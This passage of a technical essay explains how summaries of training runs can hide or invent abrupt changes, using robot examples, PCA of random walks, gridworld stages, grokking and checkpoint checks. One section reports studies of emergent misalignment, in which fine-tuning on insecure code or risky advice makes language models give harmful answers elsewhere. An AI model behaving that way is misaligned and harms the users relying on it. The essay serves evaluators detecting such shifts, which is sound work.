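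To score the summary, they used a linear regression to predict when a run converged (when its accuracy passed a threshold) from the share of its checkpoints in each hidden state. The table gives R², the share of variance in convergence time that the regression explained.

| Task | R² | Do runs take different paths? |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 0.977 | Yes |
| Modular addition, more stable training | 0.514 | No |
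| Sparse parities (a logic task) | 0.961 | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 (image classification) | 0.094 | No |
| CIFAR-100, less stable training | 0.905 | Yes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.049 | No |

The high values are less impressive than they look because, if every run has the same length and enters the final hidden state when it converges, the share of time in that state determines the convergence time exactly. Hu and colleagues note that they are not forecasting convergence from earlier checkpoints. The low values aren't clear evidence against the summaries either. Different runs on CIFAR-100 and MNIST took the same path, so their shares of time differed very little.

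The modular addition results also show that a single hidden state can cover a large change in behaviour. The first hidden state includes both the untrained network and the network after it has memorized the training examples, so training error falls almost to zero within that state. Someone who read the hidden states as stages of behaviour would miss this change.

More generally, weight statistics and behaviour can change independently. If an engineer swaps the output weights for "turn" and "brake" in the robot's network, the robot turns when it should brake and vice versa, but only the two statistics that use the trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries) can change. Conversely, in many networks, doubling one layer's weights and biases and halving the next layer's weights changes the statistics without changing any actions.

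### Discrete and continuous codes

The three methods preserve different things, and their scores are not comparable.

| | Bewley and colleagues | Omidshafiei and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Pairs of successive states | States and actions in whole episodes | 14 statistics of the weights |
| Algorithm | Repeated cuts that increase divergence | Variational autoencoder with two levels | Hidden Markov model |
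| Code | Boxes, time windows and transition probabilities | 4 or 8 numbers for the team and for each agent | One hidden state per checkpoint |
| Score | Divergence, not expressed as a share | Action error and accuracy on two properties | Variance explained in convergence time |

A discrete code has to place boundaries in a training run, even if behaviour changes gradually. Suppose the robot's probability of braking for a person rises from 1% to 100% over 100 checkpoints, one percentage point at a time. If a summary divides the run into ten equal windows and records the average probability in each, it keeps about 98% of the divergence between checkpoints. But it shows nine sudden jumps of ten points each, and no change within any window. With two windows, it keeps about 68% and shows a single jump of 50 points. A high R for the whole run is therefore no evidence that behaviour changed abruptly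 at the boundaries.

Hu and colleagues describe learning on CIFAR-100 as smooth, but their hidden Markov model still divides it into a series of states. The average size of the weights increases at every transition, which looks more like steady growth than distinct stages. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes discrete states and that a more flexible one might capture more. Bewley and colleagues suggest fuzzy time windows for the same reason, though these are somewhat harder to read.

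The LunarLander check doesn't rule out false boundaries of this kind, because the random policy didn't change at all. A better check would be to run the method on artificial data with a steady drift and count the stages it reports.

Continuous codes can instead make a sudden change look gradual. A moving average over 20 checkpoints does this if the robot starts braking between one checkpoint and the next. The continuous codes of Omidshafiei and colleagues don't average over time, so they can jump when behaviour does. But the autoencoder adds noise to its codes, which makes small differences harder to preserve. It also models the joint codes as a mixture of eight normal distributions, which encourages clusters, so the gaps between clusters are partly a product of the model, just as the boundaries between time windows are.

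### Language-model training since 2025

Researchers have since applied hidden Markov models to the pre-training of language models, still using statistics of the parameters. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers fifty pre-training runs. Most followed a single path through the hidden states, but two runs of a 410-million-parameter model took unusual paths, and in those runs the unusual weight statistics coincided with sudden drops in performance.

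*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) fits one model with five hidden states to runs that used the same data in four different orders. The runs had the same phases but spent different amounts of time in each. The paper concludes that the order of the data created no new phases "under this five-state model". A change that occurred with only one ordering could still be hidden inside one of the five states.

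*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a continuous summary of reinforcement learning that reduces the change in each weight matrix to its largest component, a rank-1 matrix. Across eight models and seven training algorithms, this component recovered over 99% of the improvement in reasoning performance and changed linearly during training. The 99% is a share of performance, so it has the same limits as other measures of return.

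*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compares the internal features of a base model, a version trained on example answers, and a version trained by reinforcement learning. It uses a *sparse crosscoder*, which describes the activations of all three models with one shared list of features. The shared list makes their internal differences easier to compare, but comparing finished models doesn't show when in training each difference arose.

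*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the training run by combining internal features with summaries that a language model writes from records of the agents' behaviour during training. According to the paper, the summaries reveal changes of strategy and failures that are hard to detect from activations alone.

An evaluator could use the classifier method to measure how much of a change such written summaries preserve. One classifier would guess the training period from full transcripts, and another from the summaries. If the first extracted 0.8 bits about the period and the second 0.4, the summaries would keep roughly half of the detectable difference. The evaluator would have to remove dates and step numbers from the transcripts and summaries, or the classifiers could identify the period without using the agents' behaviour.

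## How a smooth summary can hide an abrupt change

The code for a training run can trace a smooth curve from the first checkpoint to the last even if the agent changed abruptly. A change that took a tiny fraction of training can be missing from the curve for at least five reasons.

### Five causes

The encoder may enforce smoothness. Suppose the warehouse robot's probability of braking for a person, xₜ, jumps from 0 to 1 between two checkpoints, and an engineer chooses the codes zₜ that minimize

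Σₜ (xₜ − zₜ)² + λ Σₜ (zₜ₊₁ − zₜ)².

The second term penalizes differences between neighbouring codes. With λ = 100, no two neighbouring codes differ by more than 0.05, and the code takes about 32 checkpoints to rise from 0.1 to 0.9. The length of this rise depends only on λ, so it is not evidence of how fast the robot learned.

Averaging can dilute a change that affects only a few states. Suppose a robot brakes for people at one checkpoint but drives on at the next, which raises the share of time it drives forward from 90% to 91%. If an engineer estimates that share from 1,000 steps at each checkpoint, the difference has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, which is larger than the change. But each set of 1,000 steps includes about ten with a person in front of the robot, and the robot brakes in all of them at the first checkpoint and in none at the second.

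An abrupt change may also lie in a direction that the summary discards. Suppose the robot gradually learns to turn at junctions, becoming one percentage point more likely to turn at each of 100 checkpoints, but fails to brake for people at checkpoints 46 to 55. In a PCA weighted by how often each situation occurs, the first component is turning alone. It explains 89% of the variance and rises in a straight line. The lapse in braking is entirely in the second component, which a one-number summary leaves out.

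A network's internal computation can change while its actions stay the same. A summary of its behaviour should then stay flat, so it is a mistake to read that summary as a record of the internal computation.

Finally, the checkpoints may be too far apart. If they are 1,000 steps apart, a change that takes 10 steps and one that takes 900 can produce the same two points, joined by the same line. If the robot stops braking and starts again between two checkpoints, the plot doesn't show it. Wide spacing can also merge separate changes. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes a language model whose use of context seemed to improve at every length at the same time, and suggests that this may be because the checkpoints were further apart at that stage of training.

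### Random walks also give smooth curves

PCA plots of training need particular caution, because PCA produces smooth curves even from pure noise. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, consider a random walk

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ,

where each step ξₜ is random with an average of zero. The walk has n steps in a space with many more than n dimensions. The result follows in three stages.

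1. Random steps in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another. If their average squared length is 1, the inner product of the positions at times t and u is about the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of t and u.
2. These inner products form an n × n table. After subtraction of the average position, its eigenvectors are close to the cosine waves cos(πkt/n), for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with eigenvalues of about n²/(π²k²).
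3. The variance of component k is therefore proportional to 1/k². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, its share of the total is 6/(π²k²).

The first component explains 61% of the variance, the second 15%, and the first twelve together 95%. The first component follows half a cosine wave over time, running smoothly from one extreme to the other, and the first two components form a parabola when plotted against each other. Neither plot shows that every step was random.

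The same algebra shows how small a jump can look in such a plot. If one step halfway through a 1,000-step walk is three times as long as the others, it moves the first component by only about 1.4% of its range, which a reader would probably miss. A step ten times as long moves it by about 14%. Either jump would be harder to see near the beginning or end of the walk, where the cosine is flat.

Real training can look like a random walk, though it isn't a pure one. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein recorded the parameters of ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, in three stretches of 1,500 training steps. The principal components of the recorded parameters had variances like those of a random walk with a steady drift in one direction. In such a walk, the first component eventually follows the drift, and its share of the variance can be well above 61%. A smooth first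 component with a large share of the variance is therefore weak evidence that development was simple.

The result is about parameters. It applies to behaviour only if behaviour can vary in many more independent ways than there are checkpoints, which isn't true of the robot's nine action probabilities. For a larger behaviour matrix, a reasonable baseline is to simulate random walks with the same number of checkpoints and similar step sizes, and report how much variance their first components explain.

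### Stages of learning in a gridworld

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) studied a task small enough for a summary to be compared with the whole policy. A mouse moves up, down, left or right through an 11 × 11 grid to reach cheese, and earns more the sooner it arrives. There are only 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so the researchers could calculate every action probability and the exact *regret*, which is the best possible expected return minus the policy's own.

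In a fraction α of episodes, the cheese could be anywhere. In the rest, it was in the top left corner. For α = 0.6 and a discount factor of 0.98, most of the 25 training runs passed through three stages, which the paper calls phases 1, 2b and 3. (It also defines a phase 2a.)

| Phase | Policy | Result with cheese in the corner | Result with cheese anywhere | Local learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
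| 1 | Up or left, with equal probability | Wastes moves against the walls | Often misses the cheese | 28 |
| 2a | Shortest path to the corner | Optimal | Finds the cheese only by luck | Not reported |
| 2b | Shortest path to the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | Optimal | Finds the cheese in 29% of levels | 126 |
| 3 | Shortest path to the cheese | Optimal | Optimal | 329 |

The 29% comes from counting positions. A mouse that only moves up and left cannot reach cheese that is below it or to its right.

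The *local learning coefficient* measures the complexity of a trained network by how tightly good performance constrains its parameters. Nearby parameter settings whose regret is within ε of the network's own form a region, whose volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε shrinks. The exponent λ is the coefficient. If the regret curves upwards in all d directions, like a bowl, λ is d/2. If the parameters can move in some directions without affecting the regret, λ is lower and the solution counts as simpler.

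The coefficient cannot be computed exactly for a large network, so Elliott and colleagues estimate it by repeatedly adding noise to the parameters while pulling them towards low regret and back towards their starting values. The estimate is 1,000 times the average rise in regret, so the same procedure raised regret on average by about 0.03 in phase 1 and 0.33 in phase 3.

Regret fell in steps, and the coefficient rose sharply at each one. The averages of the two for the three phases did not lie on a straight line, so the coefficient was not just regret rescaled. The overall size of the weights grew steadily from about 70 to 77, and a summary based on it would have changed smoothly through both transitions. Some of the statistics that Hu and colleagues fed into their hidden Markov models are similar to this one.

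Within phase 3, the coefficient drifted down in every run while the policy and its regret barely changed. The researchers interpret this as a shift during training towards simpler representations of the same policy. A policy-level code fitted to actions could therefore be accurate and still miss this gradual internal change.

The choice of states can completely hide an abrupt change, as the corner-only episodes show. When the cheese is in the corner, agents in phases 2a, 2b and 3 all take a shortest path there and have zero regret. An evaluator who used only these episodes could record perfect behaviour on both sides of the transition from 2b to 3, although the agent had switched from heading for the corner to heading for the cheese. The agents in CoinRun posed the same problem. When Elliott and colleagues estimated the coefficient from corner-only episodes, it still often spiked or changed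 direction at this transition. These estimates were much noisier, so they would be useful for prompting more tests but would not reliably detect the change.

The paper also offers a theory of why learning should proceed in jumps. An idealized Bayesian learner that has seen n episodes prefers the policy with the lowest value of

n × regret + λ log n.

With little data, the learner can prefer a simple policy to a better but more complex one. If the coefficients are 28 and 126 and the regrets differ by 0.1, for example, it switches to the complex policy at about 8,900 episodes. Ordinary training has not been proved to behave like this learner. The experiments support the prediction in one small environment, and even there some settings led agents to skip phase 2b.

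### Breakthroughs inside a smooth loss curve

If a network learns 100 equally important skills, each in a single jump at a different time, its average loss falls by 1% of the total at each jump and looks almost smooth. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such jumps by splitting the loss in two ways. They followed each test example separately, and they divided each change in its loss among directions in the space of weights. For example x and direction b, the part of the change between two checkpoints is approximately

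⟨b, ∇L(x; θₜ)⟩ × ⟨b, θₜ₊₁ − θₜ⟩,

where θₜ is the vector of weights. This is the slope of the loss along b times the distance the weights moved along b. The researchers added a correction for curvature, used directions in which the loss curved most strongly, and grouped examples with similar histories.

Researchers trained a model with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers and measured its losses every 20 steps. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer by position, but it did not separate sums that required carrying a 1 from sums that didn't. Carries made up at most 51% of any group. When the losses were split by direction, one group was 97% carries. Some of this gap may come from having more attempts, since the method forms groups for dozens of directions and 97% is the best result.

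The average loss levelled off at about step 1,000. After that point, 35.5% of the groups had a breakthrough in their split losses, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves. Kangaslahti and colleagues place the breakthrough in a curve f at the time t that maximizes

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)].

Every curve has a sharpest bend, even if it bends gently, so the formula can locate that bend without showing that the change is abrupt. For a loss, which falls as the model learns, the formula as printed also gives the end of a drop instead of its start. The paper's examples do include sudden changes in components of the loss, both in the addition model and in a 40-million-parameter model of English, while the average losses stay smooth.

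### Grokking, where the internal change is gradual

*Grokking* shows the opposite pattern. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on modular addition, the task Hu and colleagues also used. The network soon gave correct answers for all the pairs of numbers it was trained on, which were 30% of those possible. It kept failing on the other pairs until its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

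The researchers worked out that the finished network represents each number as rotations at five main frequencies and combines the rotations using trigonometric identities. They then returned to earlier checkpoints and measured the loss twice, once with only those frequencies kept and once with only those frequencies removed. Both measures changed continuously before accuracy jumped. The general method had formed gradually alongside the memorized answers, and accuracy jumped only as training removed the memorization.

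A summary based on the five frequencies would therefore look smooth and accurately describe the internal change. It would be misleading only if read as a description of what the network could do on new inputs. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), these measures also can't easily give a warning during the run, because researchers usually derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

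### Misalignment that appears during fine-tuning

*Emergent misalignment* occurs when further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a language model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Turner and colleagues produced this effect with a very small adapter (a set of added weights) and identified a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned regimes.

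In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code, scoring the alignment of their answers from 0 to 10 throughout training. Only two models became misaligned in both training runs. In one of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference in scores stayed near zero until step 8 of 40 and then grew sharply. By then, the model had already learned 93% of the coding task in one run and all of it in the other. A summary that tracked only progress on the task would have levelled off just before the misalignment began.

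The spacing of the checkpoints limits the evidence for a sharp onset. According to the paper's text, they are five steps apart, but the steps in its table are multiples of four. Either way, one gap covers at least a tenth of the run. Across all seven runs with misalignment, the last safe checkpoint ranged from step 8 to step 36. But a checkpoint counted as "safe" if the difference was not statistically significant, so a slow decline could also have gone undetected at first.

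The change was more gradual in other experiments. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), misalignment mostly rose as the logarithm of the training loss fell. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that misalignment appeared in far fewer steps with training on example answers than with reinforcement learning. How abruptly misalignment appears may therefore depend on the model, the data and the training method.

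Rao and colleagues tested whether a turn in the adapter's weights reliably marks the change. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At each step, they compared the direction the weights had moved over the previous five steps with the direction they moved over the next five. A sudden turn appeared near step 200 of the first stage but not in the later stages. Across training, such signals did not consistently follow the rate of misaligned answers.

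The behavioural result was also fragile. At first, the model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Most of this rapid recovery disappeared when the lengths were matched.

### Jumps that come from the metric

A plot can also show a jump where the underlying change is smooth. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), as summarized in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), examined abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger language models. They argued that many of these jumps come from scores with thresholds or other nonlinear rules. With continuous measures, they found mostly smooth improvement.

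Suppose a robot has to make 50 correct decisions in a row to finish a route, and its errors are independent.

| Correct decisions | Routes finished without an error |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 7.7% |
| 99% | 60.5% |

When an agent improves steadily at each decision, the rate at which it finishes routes appears to leap late. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) points out that sparse checkpoints make this worse. If an evaluator had only the first and last rows, the change would look abrupt. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) found that performance on some tasks improved smoothly through training, even though comparing the final checkpoints of different models suggested a breakthrough.

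Top-action agreement has a threshold as well. Suppose the robot can only brake for a person or drive on. If its probability of braking falls from 51% to 49%, its most probable action changes to driving on, although the KL divergence between the two policies in that state is only about 0.001 bits. The apparent jump comes from the metric if the robot samples its actions, but a robot that always takes its most probable action really has stopped braking. Finishing a route is similar, because a customer who needs the delivery cares whether the robot completes the whole route.

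Some jumps remain with continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored checkpoints on two collections of exam questions using the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, a squared error on probabilities. Both measures still improved suddenly once pre-training loss fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, and notes that Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some discontinuities could be genuine.

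Their argument is a good reason to distrust a jump that appears in only one thresholded score, but it doesn't justify assuming that a change was gradual because the average loss is smooth. As the carrying example shows, an average can easily hide a jump. The steps in Elliott and colleagues' experiment are harder to dismiss as artefacts, because regret is an expected value that varies continuously with the action probabilities.

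### Checks for an abrupt change

The easiest check is to plot the summary's error at every checkpoint instead of averaging it over the run. In the example of the robot that stops braking from checkpoint 46 to 55, the squared error of the one-component summary is 81 times as large during the lapse as outside it. But if the lapse lasts from checkpoint 26 to 75, the robot's average policy brakes half the time, so the error is the same size at every checkpoint and only its sign changes. The evaluator should therefore plot signed errors for each situation separately.

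A *change-point test* looks for a time at which the data before and after differ by more than chance would explain. The evaluator should run it on the original behaviour, since a test on the codes can't recover what the encoder removed. Suppose the robot has ten separate encounters at each checkpoint, and brakes in all ten at one checkpoint and none at the next. The probability of so extreme a split by chance is about 1 in 92,000. Comparing adjacent checkpoints across 100 checkpoints and three situations takes 297 tests, but the chance of a false alarm this extreme in any of them is still only about 0.3%.

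Steady drift can also produce a significant difference between the early and late parts of a run. To show that a change was abrupt, the evaluator has to compare the largest change between neighbouring checkpoints with the usual size of such changes. It helps to query every checkpoint on the same states, including rare ones, and to compare action probabilities directly. Elliott and colleagues did this for all 14,520 states when they measured each policy's distance from the known phases. In most other environments, the evaluator would have to choose the states and would not know the phases in advance.

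When a large change falls between two checkpoints, the next step is to resume training from the earlier one and save more often. If a 1,000-step gap contains a single lasting change, an evaluator who saves every step can find it with about ten tests by repeatedly halving the interval. The rerun needs the saved optimizer state and the same data order, and even then it may not reproduce the original exactly. A logarithmic time axis can also make a gradual change late in training look abrupt. On an axis from step 1 to step 10,000, the last 1,000 steps take up about 1% of the width.

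Internal measures are most useful when behaviour appears constant or when the evaluator suspects that the tests cover too narrow a range of states. They can require a lot of computation. With Elliott and colleagues' settings, one estimate of the local learning coefficient for a single checkpoint of a small gridworld agent used 144 million simulated levels. Internal measures also need testing against known changes in behaviour and against stretches of training with no such change, because, as Rao and colleagues found, a spike can appear at one transition but not at the next.
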